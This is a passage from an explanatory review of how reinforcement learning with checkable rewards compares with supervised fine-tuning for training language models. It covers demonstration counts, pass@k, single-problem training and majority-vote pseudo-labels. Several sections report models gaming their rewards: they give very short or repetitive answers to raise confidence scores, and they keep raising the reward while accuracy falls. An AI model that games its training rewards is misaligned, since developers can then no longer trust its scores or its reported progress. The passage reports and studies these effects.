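R1-Zero is the main evidence on the other side. Reinforcement learning worked very well even though DeepSeek pretrained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding text written by models. However, DeepSeek found that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model had still seen some model-written text. It was also about 100 times the size of the smaller Olmo. A very large model may learn enough reasoning from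 ordinary text for reinforcement learning to work, while a smaller one may need traces. No one has tested this by training the same large model with and without them.

Some recipes now include more supervised stages. Lambert describes one that several developers adopted in 2026, including DeepSeek for its V4 model. The developer starts with a shared supervised stage, then makes several specialist models, each with its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The final model writes its own attempts and learns from the specialists' assessments of them. A developer with five specialists would run six rounds of supervised fine-tuning, compared with one for InstructGPT.

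### Getting by with 128 demonstrations

Even if demonstrations help, a developer may not need many. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, tested this with a method called FEST. They took a public set of about 46,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, kept the solutions to 128 randomly chosen problems, and used only the final answers to the rest. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already specialized in mathematics.

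FEST trains on both kinds of problem at once. For the problems with answers only, it uses GRPO. For the 128 with worked solutions, it compares each demonstration with an attempt by the model and trains the model to prefer the demonstration:

```
loss = - log σ( β · (d - m) )

d = log( demonstration's probability now / its probability before training )
m = the same quantity for the model's own attempt
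σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))
```

The strength of each update is proportional to σ(β(m − d)), so it weakens as the model comes to favour the demonstration. With β = 0.01, the factor starts at 0.5, because d and m are both zero. It falls to about 0.05 once d exceeds m by 300, which is plausible for solutions thousands of tokens long. Without this weakening, the model would memorize the 128 solutions, since it trains on them hundreds of times. The method also uses different values of β for problems the model can and can't solve. A second version keeps this weighting but replaces the push away from the model's own attempts with a GRPO penalty.

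The second version averaged 42.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.8% for reinforcement learning on the answer-only problems. Adding the 128 demonstration problems to reinforcement learning without their solutions gave 40.6%, so part of the gap came from having more problems. With two other random sets of 128 demonstrations, FEST scored 41.3% and 41.2%. Across the three sets, the gain over the 39.8% baseline was 1.4 to 2.6 points, while repeated evaluations of a single model varied by about one point.

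Imitating the 128 solutions alongside reinforcement learning, with the same fading weights, reached only 39.9%. Almost all the benefit depended on contrasting the demonstrations with the model's own attempts.

Earlier papers had reported large advantages for methods that mix demonstrations into reinforcement learning. Yan, Schwing and Wang found that raising the learning rate from one millionth to five millionths was enough for reinforcement learning without demonstrations to match one of these methods, ReLIFT, even when ReLIFT had the full set of worked solutions. Some of the apparent need for demonstrations therefore came from comparisons with poorly tuned reinforcement learning.

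FEST still needed the answers to the other 46,000 or so problems, and it began with a model that had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. Its demonstrations came from an existing dataset, so the number 128 measures how many examples the method used, not how much people had to write. Most of the experiments used this one small model and tested it on mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the two versions of FEST scored 38.7% and 36.3%, against 34.8% for plain reinforcement learning. The researchers leave larger models and tasks such as writing code to future work.

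### Less teaching, more computing

Skipping supervised fine-tuning saves very little computing. DeepSeek trained on the roughly 4.3 billion tokens in R1's second supervised stage two or three times, which amounts to less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in the base model's pretraining. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 together took about 142,000 processor-hours, equal to the 5% of pretraining that Lambert reports. R1-Zero, which was trained without demonstrations, used 101,000 of those hours, more than twice as many as R1.

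The ratios for newer models, over 1.7 for Beam and an estimated 4 for Inkling 2 Small, come from very different amounts of computing. Lambert puts Beam's reinforcement learning at about 7.1 million processor-hours, with more than 100 million attempts. Inkling 2 Small took about 0.44 million hours, and its ratio is high largely because its pretraining run was unusually short, at less than three days. Beam is therefore the better example of how much computing developers now use for this stage. It made roughly 20 times as many attempts as R1-Zero, on much faster processors.

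Industry-wide estimates are consistent with this. Lambert reproduces a chart by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their computing. Pretraining's share falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while the share for reinforcement learning and other later training rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts. In a typical run for Olmo 3, each step took about 1,000 seconds, and updating the weights took only 125 of those. For the larger model, Ettinger and colleagues used 20 machines to generate attempts and 8 to train. Its reinforcement learning took about 26 days on 224 processors, or 140,000 processor-hours. This was about 13% of the compute used for pretraining and 15 times that of a single supervised run. Supervised fine-tuning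 is therefore a small part of the total compute, even in a recipe with more than two million supervised examples.

A developer who replaces demonstrations with reinforcement learning uses computing time instead of people's time. This may be very worthwhile, especially for problems that few people can solve, but it does not make training cheaper to run.

### How much of the model changes

Reinforcement learning seems to alter fewer of a model's weights than supervised fine-tuning does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning and preference training left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights effectively unchanged, including 86.0% for R1-Zero despite thousands of training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

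The changed weights were spread fairly evenly through the network, and different training runs changed some of the same ones. In one experiment with two random seeds, about 60% of the weights altered in one run were also altered in the other, against 37% expected by chance. The researchers also repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to the originals and did slightly better on the tests. One scored 72.2% on competition mathematics, up from the original's 69.8%. This can't yet save much work, because finding out which weights to freeze required a full training run.

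Mukherjee and colleagues think so few weights change mainly because the model trains on text close to what it would write anyway. Penalties for moving away from the starting model made little difference. They also found few changes after rejection-sampling fine-tuning, even though it is a supervised method. If they are right, who wrote the training text matters more than whether the training is supervised or uses reinforcement learning.

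Rounding and learning rates may also explain part of the contrast. The published models store each weight with only two or three significant digits. A stored weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so smaller changes disappear when the developer saves the model. R1-Zero's learning rate was 0.000003, while R1's supervised stages started at 0.00005, about 17 times as high. Many of the R1-Zero weights that appear unchanged may have moved by amounts too small to record.

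The 14% of weights that changed in R1-Zero is still a large number, about 94 billion, and changing them was enough to raise the number of AIME problems the model solved from 5 to 23.

Low-rank adapters, the small added matrices that LoRA trains in place of the original weights, can be enough in some cases. Chaudhry's successful GRPO runs trained nothing else. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, and it can change the matrix in at most 16 independent directions. Mukherjee and colleagues found that full reinforcement learning changed matrices in more than 99% of the possible directions, but that figure counts tiny and large changes equally, so a few directions could still account for most of the effect.

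"Less fine-tuning" can mean fewer human demonstrations, less computing, or smaller changes to the weights. Only the first has good support, mainly for reasoning tasks with checkable answers. Developers use more computing than before, and most still do a great deal of supervised fine-tuning on text that models wrote. Training on a model's own attempts does tend to change the weights less, but this doesn't reduce the number of problems and answers that people must supply or the computing needed to generate the attempts.

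## What the pretrained model already supplies

RLVR depends on the model already producing correct attempts some of the time. At the start of training, R1-Zero solved about 5 of the 30 AIME problems, an ability it got from pretraining on text written mostly by people. If RLVR only makes such abilities more reliable, the result still relies on that human text, and the small number of demonstrations understates how much human data it needed. If RLVR creates new abilities, more of the apparent saving in human data is real.

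### Separating reliability from ability

Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with a test that allows one attempt per problem, so they use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over the test's problems. If attempts are independent, pass@k for a single problem with pass rate p is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually make a larger number, n, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts would contain a correct one:

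```
pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and the base model occasionally solves A but never B. The table shows two possible results of training.

| | Pass rate on A | Pass rate on B | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
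| Before training | 5% | 0% | 2.5% | 49.7% |
| More reliable on A | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| Newly able to solve B | 50% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

Ordinary accuracy, which is pass@1, rises to 40% either way. Only pass@100 shows whether the model has learned to solve B.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by RLVR, using mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

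A model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach a right answer by luck. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model solved 25 such problems, and it used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them by valid reasoning. Programming problems showed the same pattern, and a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test of a program.

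Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR concentrates probability on reasoning that the base model could already produce. This makes rewarded solutions easier to sample, but rarer ones that would solve other problems become less likely to appear. In one of their training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature to restore some variety helped only slightly.

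By contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on demonstrations of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model across the whole range of k. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found a similar contrast when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either DAPO, a variant of GRPO, or supervised fine-tuning. With one attempt at each Minerva question, the DAPO model scored 40.8% and the supervised model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the DAPO model scored 55.2%, below the untrained model's 63.2%, while the supervised model scored 66.9%.

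Chaudhry's results also fit this view. When each model had 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the base model solved 98.0% of them, the GRPO models 95.7% to 96.7%, and the models trained with rejection sampling 94.0% to 96.3%. The GRPO models were far more accurate than the base model on a single attempt. The gap between GRPO and the base model at 64 attempts is too small to show that training reduced the range of problems the model could solve. The test also could hardly have shown a gain, since the base model left only two problems unsolved.

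### Evidence of new abilities

Most of these tests used mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily. The 2025 ProRL paper argued that RLVR can add much more in other areas. Its recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning uses GRPO with several measures to keep the model exploring during a long run. One measure periodically resets the reference model, so that the penalty for moving away from it does not hold the model near its starting point.

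Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, tested the released models question by question, usually with thousands of attempts at each. Of about 3,400 questions, the second version solved 48 that its starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance alone would produce some gains and losses, but their numbers should be roughly equal.

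These totals combine tasks with very different results. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of questions with one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved every question with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other tasks, including a different version of graph colouring, ProRL still solved more questions at the largest number of attempts tested. So prolonged training increased the range of questions the model could solve on some tasks, but reduced it on a larger number of tasks. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

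The best explanation for the mixed results comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, because they controlled everything their models had seen. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on computer-generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. Then they trained the models with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

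On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed even with 128 attempts. The gains in pass@128 reached 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RLVR adds abilities when pretraining has left room for them and the training problems are just beyond what the model does well. Studies that test only familiar kinds of problem would therefore show only better reliability.

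*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) supports parts of both views. The researchers trained five models and tested them on three mathematics benchmarks. Compared with the starting models, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while their method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 attempts per problem to find problems the model could barely solve or could not solve. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then ran GRPO. The fine-tuning was meant to produce the first successes for GRPO to reinforce. The new abilities therefore seem to have needed demonstrations, though very few.

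Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used GRPO without a teacher to expand the range of problems a model could solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with carefully checked answers, and it beat the base model on both pass@k and single attempts. Wu and colleagues had started from the same model and found that DAPO reduced the number of problems solved on four of six benchmarks. The experiments used different data and algorithms, so the outcome may depend on training details that neither team isolated.

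### What pass@k cannot settle

Lucky guesses become a serious problem when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts, and would almost certainly be right at least once in 8,192, the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues used for mathematics. Language models do not guess this blindly, but some of their successes at large k may still be luck.

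The starting model may also get more answers right by luck than the trained model, because its answers are more varied. Wu and colleagues found that the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 for the starting model to 0.66 for ProRL. Reading the reasoning would show which correct answers were lucky, but researchers have done this for only a few dozen problems.

The limit on k causes the opposite error. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a test with 8,192 attempts has only an 8% chance of finding a solution. Training that raised the pass rate to one half would usually look like it had created a new ability. In the strictest sense no ability is new, because a language model gives every text some probability above zero. Even a proof that was in no pretraining text, as in the mathematical discoveries of 2026, does not show which stage of training made it possible. "Newly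 able" can only mean that the model now solves a problem it previously failed to solve within a stated number of attempts.

Whether training taught the model new solutions or made existing ones more likely may hardly matter to its users. Few of them can make 2,048 attempts and check them all, so going from 12% to 96% on the first attempt is a very large improvement. The distinction matters more for counting human data, because a solution the base model could already produce came from something in its pretraining.

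### Habits that make reinforcement learning work

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, investigated what the pretrained model supplies. They gave two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

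The researchers looked in the models' solutions for four habits: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. To test whether the habits caused the difference in performance, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen.

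Llama did just as well when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they showed the habits. When the researchers removed the reasoning or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%. So the examples had to show how to search for an answer, but they didn't have to reach the correct one.

Pretraining can supply the same habits. Gandhi and colleagues used a larger Qwen model to find mathematics web pages that showed these habits and rewrite each page as a question, some thinking and an answer. They prepared a second set in the same way from pages that showed almost none of the habits. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, a tiny amount for pretraining. Llama matched Qwen's improvement under reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the first set, but improved little after further pretraining on the second. Backtracking and checking were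 uncommon even in web text selected for mathematics, which may be why one family of models picked them up and another did not.

Another likely reason is midtraining. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which Llama models, after midtraining on structured reasoning, gained about as much from reinforcement learning as stronger Qwen models did. This makes Qwen a poor guide to what RLVR can do in general, regardless of the disputed reports that Qwen models improve even when the rewards are wrong. Many RLVR experiments, including Chaudhry's, used Qwen models.

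A model may need only simple examples of a subject before reinforcement learning can build on them. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models almost entirely on problems set in one context, such as a zoo, and varied how many were set in a second, such as a school. The pretraining problems from the second context were all very easy, with two operations each. Half the problems in reinforcement learning then came from that context. When the second context made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models did not learn to solve problems set in it. At 1%, reinforcement learning improved results even on problems with 20 operations.

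### Starting reinforcement learning during pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how much pretraining RLVR needs. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They trained the copies in three ways: with GRPO alone, with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

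Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, GRPO alone beat supervised fine-tuning on pass@1 and matched the two combined, without using any worked solutions. The supervised runs used one solution per problem. When the researchers supplied all of the roughly 23 available, supervised fine-tuning beat GRPO on pass@8 and pass@32.

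The earliest successes were unreliable. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), a February blog post about an earlier version of the paper, reports that for copies of the model taken between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved greatly and others not at all, depending only on the random seed. The researchers made four runs for these copies and reported the best. At 4 billion tokens, a good run and a bad one earned nearly identical rewards in training, so a developer watching only the reward could not have told them apart.

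Bansal and colleagues also found that GRPO alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but GRPO after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. They argue that the supervised stage largely causes the narrowing. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw narrowing in mathematics models that had skipped this stage. Thirty-two attempts are also rather few to detect narrowing, since Chaudhry's GRPO models were clearly ahead of the base model at 8 attempts and level with it at 64.

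GRPO was less successful on the competition problems of MATH. In the February results, it added 5 to 10 points to the copies' scores but never caught up with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then tried two changes to pretraining. A model four times as large started with higher scores but gained no more from GRPO. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the original model's pretraining made the gains much larger, and GRPO then matched supervised fine-tuning with one solution per problem, without using the demonstrations.

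### Counting the earlier human data

When a reinforcement-learning run is reported to have used no demonstrations and a few thousand answers, those figures count the human work added at that stage. They are useful to a developer who already has a suitable base model, since that developer does avoid paying people to write solutions. Much of the pretraining text was already on the web, written by people for their own reasons, and one pretrained model can be used for many later training runs.

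The number leaves out some of the human data behind the result. After 4 billion tokens, the model in the early experiment had been trained on roughly 800 million tokens of mathematics, if the share of mathematics stayed constant throughout. No team of contractors could write that much for one training run. Some of the text used to prepare newer models for reinforcement learning comes from other models, but those models were also trained on people's writing.

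A model's own checked attempts can therefore replace demonstrations only where pretraining has supplied the basic skills. In a field with little written material, almost every attempt could fail even with a perfect verifier. The developer could add text about the field to pretraining or write some demonstrations, but either would bring back human work that the count for the reinforcement-learning stage leaves out. The experiments with controlled pretraining suggest that simple examples may be enough, but they used models with 100 million weights and arithmetic problems generated by a program.

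## How few human answers are enough

Even with a well-prepared base model, RLVR needs problems and a way to check the answers. The third premise of the case against human teaching is that people need to supply only a few reference answers, or that the model can supply them itself. Researchers have tested this by cutting the number of reference answers from thousands to one, then to none, and by having the model write the problems too.

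### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the small mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one geometry problem. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with 1,209.

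Training on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail worked nearly as well. The untrained model could already do most of the problem, and its answers varied mainly because of the last step, taking the cube root of 2,048. The researchers filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight attempts at each copy, or 1,024 attempts per training step. Within 100 training steps the model almost always got the problem right, but its scores on other problems kept improving for more than 1,000 steps after that. Late in training, it surrounded the correct calculation for the sail problem with gibberish in several languages, while its answers to test questions stayed readable.

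Much of the improvement did not depend on knowing the correct answer to the sail problem. The untrained model often failed to put its answer in the required box, and on about 40% of MATH500 questions it ended by repeating itself. When the researchers rewarded any attempt that stated an answer in the right form, correct or not, MATH500 accuracy reached 65.4%. It reached 72.8% when the answer to the sail problem also had to match the reference. The reward for form alone therefore produced about 80% of the gain on MATH500, and about two thirds of the gain on the six-benchmark average. The rest depended on the problem used. When the researchers reduced the problem to the bare cube root, the model did hardly better than with the reward for form.

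Putting a solved problem in the prompt can produce some of the same gain as training on it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 51.0% on MATH500 without help, 75.4% when its prompt included the sail problem and a solution it had written itself, and 79.2% after training on the problem. This fits the evidence that RLVR often makes existing abilities more reliable. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the sail problem raised its average score by only 1.5 points, and training it on all 1,209 problems raised it by only 2.3.

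The count of one also excludes the labelled problems the researchers used to make their selection. They first trained the model on all 1,209 for 500 steps, then ranked them by how much the model's accuracy on each had varied. The ranking turned out not to matter much. Of 14 problems they tried singly, some from the bottom of the list, 12 raised MATH500 accuracy by at least 28 points. Of the other two, one had a wrong reference answer and one was too hard. But the researchers also used the six benchmarks to choose which saved version of the model to report, which takes many more reference answers. They point out that training on one problem doesn't reduce the amount of computing needed and may increase it.

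In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology as well. A synthetic problem designed to combine several disciplines did better than any natural one. Here too, the effort goes into choosing or designing the problem rather than answering it.

### Choosing 100 problems from 1,500

A developer who can collect a hundred answers rather than one has to choose which problems to collect them for. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) compared training on easy problems with training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones. They wrote programs that generate three kinds of puzzle: counting numbers that meet certain conditions, finding structures in graphs (networks of points and links), and tracking objects that move and turn on a grid. They trained Qwen3-4B with low-rank adapters,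 using the same number of steps for every training set within each kind of puzzle. The table gives accuracy on new problems of mixed difficulty.

| Puzzle and training set | No training | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
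| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Grid, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Grid, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

On counting, 100 mixed problems did as well as 500 easy ones, which is why the paper claims up to five times the sample efficiency. On graphs, easy problems were better at every size. Harder graphs take longer to describe and reason about, so the model often ran out of tokens before answering and learned little from them.

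Bauer and colleagues ran each configuration once, and the counting and grid tests had only 200 problems, so chance could easily shift a score by three or four points. The test problems also had the same mixture of difficulty as the mixed training sets, which favours those sets. It is still reasonable to conclude that variety helps when the model can finish its attempts, but the factor of five is the best case on one kind of puzzle.

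More data sometimes lowered accuracy. With mixed counting problems, it fell from 44.2% to 35.5% as the training set grew from 100 to 500 problems. The number of training steps was fixed, so each problem in the larger set got fewer updates, and the model was still improving when training stopped.

To sort the problems by difficulty, Bauer and colleagues generated more than 1,500 of each kind and had ten models attempt every one. Picking a training set of 100 therefore meant checking over 15,000 attempts. This took little human effort because a program computed the reference answers. If people had to supply them, choosing 100 problems this way would take 1,500 human answers.

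The same caution applies to DEPO, a method presented in *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2026). DEPO selects 20% of the training data for diversity, difficulty and influence on the model. During training, it skips problems that offer little left to explore and revisits those it has neglected. Compared with GRPO on the full set, it was 1.85 times as fast on AIME 2024 and 1.66 times as fast on AIME 2025. But it screens five problems for every one it keeps, and measuring difficulty usually means checking attempts against known answers, so DEPO mainly saves computing.

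### Taking the majority answer as correct

A developer with no reference answers can use the model's most common answer instead. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model makes many attempts at each problem, and a program finds the most common final answer. Attempts that match this answer, called the pseudo-label, get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Training is otherwise the same as in ordinary RLVR. The method needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits numerical and multiple-choice answers better than essays.

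It relies on the most common answer usually being right. Suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts it by 20%, and the problem asks for the overall change. The right answer is a fall of 4%, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. In eight attempts, the model answers "no change" five times and "down 4%" three times. GRPO then assigns these advantages:

| Answer | Attempts | Advantage with the reference answer | Advantage with the majority answer |
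| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Down 4% | 3 | +1.29 | −1.29 |
| No change | 5 | −0.77 | +0.77 |

Every sign is reversed, so the update goes in the wrong direction. The next eight attempts will probably contain even more wrong answers, which will again form the majority.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. If the majority answer now has a share p of the probability, training to completion on that reward would change its share to

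```
new share = p · w / ( p · w + 1 - p ),   where w = e^(1/β)
```

Here β is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the current model. Since w is greater than 1, the majority answer's share always grows. A real update makes only part of this change. If each round doubled the odds of the majority answer, "no change" would rise from 62.5% to 77%, 87% and then 93%, and the right answer would fall from 37.5% to 7%. If five of the eight attempts had been right, the right answer would have risen to 93% instead. He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more probable, the model ends up giving that answer every time.

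Training of this kind therefore strengthens the model's existing preferences. The researchers saw the same effect when they trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident in its most probable answer without changing whether that answer was correct.

### How long the gains last

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with reference answers and once with majority answers. Early on, the majority answers worked as well or better. Then accuracy on the test benchmarks fell while the reward kept rising, because the model's attempts increasingly agreed on wrong answers. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalties and number of attempts, but accuracy still declined in nearly every setting. The most stable setting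 lasted about 1,000 steps.

They also tested four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own text. Self-certainty, which compares the model's predictions with random guessing, failed slowly, as majority voting did. Rewarding the total probability of an attempt led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because a model can predict a repeated phrase with high confidence.

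Small training sets avoided the collapse. With 32 or 128 problems, the model stayed stable for all 600 steps, while with 512 or more it began to exploit the reward. The model can learn to give consistent answers to 32 problems without changing much elsewhere. TTRL was originally meant for this kind of small set, the unlabelled questions of a test the model is about to take. In one such run on 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then held steady, and accuracy on a different competition also improved.

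Scores on other benchmarks improved even when the researchers chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model may have learned to present an answer properly, as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did when its reward didn't depend on correctness. A rising test score is therefore weak evidence that the majority answers were correct.

The starting model matters more than the settings. Under majority voting on the 17,000 problems, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a 1.5B Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning remained stable throughout. Across seven models, those that stayed stable longer also gained more from ordinary RLVR, so He and colleagues propose a short run with majority answers as a way to choose a base model. This test requires reference answers, although they describe it as needing none, because they define collapse as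 the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate.

### Buying the answers that matter most

If wrong majority answers cause the collapse, removing them should prevent it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Self-Belief Misleads* by leaving out every problem whose majority answer was wrong, and training remained stable. In practice a developer doesn't know which majority answers are wrong, so the researchers asked which problems would be worth paying a person to answer.

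They measure the value of an answer by how much it would change the update, which they compute as the distance between the two lists of advantages:

```
value of the answer = √( Σ (advantage with reference answer - advantage with majority answer)² )
```

For the price problem this is 5.66, the highest value possible with eight attempts. If the majority had been right, it would be 0, since the true answer would change nothing. If all eight attempts were wrong but five agreed, it would be 2.83. The true answer would then only remove a harmful update, because GRPO makes no update from a group with no correct attempt.

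Nobody can compute this value before buying the answer, so the researchers' method, CARE, predicts it. One small network estimates whether the majority answer is right, using the spread of answers, the lengths of the attempts and the language model's internal activations. CARE trains the language model on the majority answers that look most reliable. For the remaining problems, a second small network predicts the value of the true answer. CARE buys the answers with the highest predicted value and drops the other problems from that round. Both networks learn from the answers bought so far.

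The researchers trained three Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems with a budget of 20% of the answers. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Source of answers | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority only (TTRL) | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% bought at random, majority for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
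| 20% bought by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All reference answers | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between majority voting and full labelling. Collecting human answers for a random 20% of problems, the same share CARE used, closed none of the gap, because the wrong majority answers on the other problems stayed in the training data. Models trained on the random 20% alone did better than models that also used majority answers for the rest. Dropping doubtful problems is therefore as important as choosing which human answers to collect. Even selecting answers by their true value, which requires knowing them all beforehand, did worse than CARE when the remaining majority answers were kept.

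The share of problems that need human answers could be higher than 20%. The budget applies to the problems in each batch, and training went through the set twice. If CARE chose different problems the second time, people would have had to answer up to 40% of the set. The experiment didn't collect new answers, since the dataset already contained them and they were only revealed on request.

In *DE-Venus*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a common software framework for such methods and report results with even fewer answers. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on hard mathematics problems, 10% of which had reference answers. The best method, GeoMin, uses the labelled problems to learn how the model's internal activations differ between right and wrong attempts. It then keeps an unlabelled problem only if the attempts that gave the majority answer resemble right ones and the others resemble wrong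 ones. GeoMin averaged 47.9% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.7% for training with all the answers and 42.7% for majority voting with none. On general reasoning, it scored 69.5%, compared with 69.0% for training with all the answers.

In another experiment, before training began, Yang and colleagues chose which problems to label. Their best selection method, PivotTrace, estimates the model's uncertainty from patterns of attention in its reasoning, so it doesn't need any answers to rank problems. They obtained answers to the most uncertain 29.3% of about 14,000 problems, roughly 4,100 in all, and discarded the 42.1% that seemed easiest. The trained model scored 0.3 points higher in mathematics than one trained on every problem with full labels. Leads this small could easily be chance, but even matching full labelling with 10% or 30% of the answers would save much human work.

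Yang and colleagues also tried the methods on a commercial task, predicting which range a loan customer's credit limit should fall in, with 500 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones. On a scale where training on the labelled cases alone scores 100, adding the unlabelled cases with majority answers scored 97, and GeoMin scored 114. Outside mathematics, a model's most common answer may be a poor guide, and a developer with only 500 labelled cases can do better by ignoring the unlabelled data than by training on majority answers for all of it.

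### Models that write their own problems

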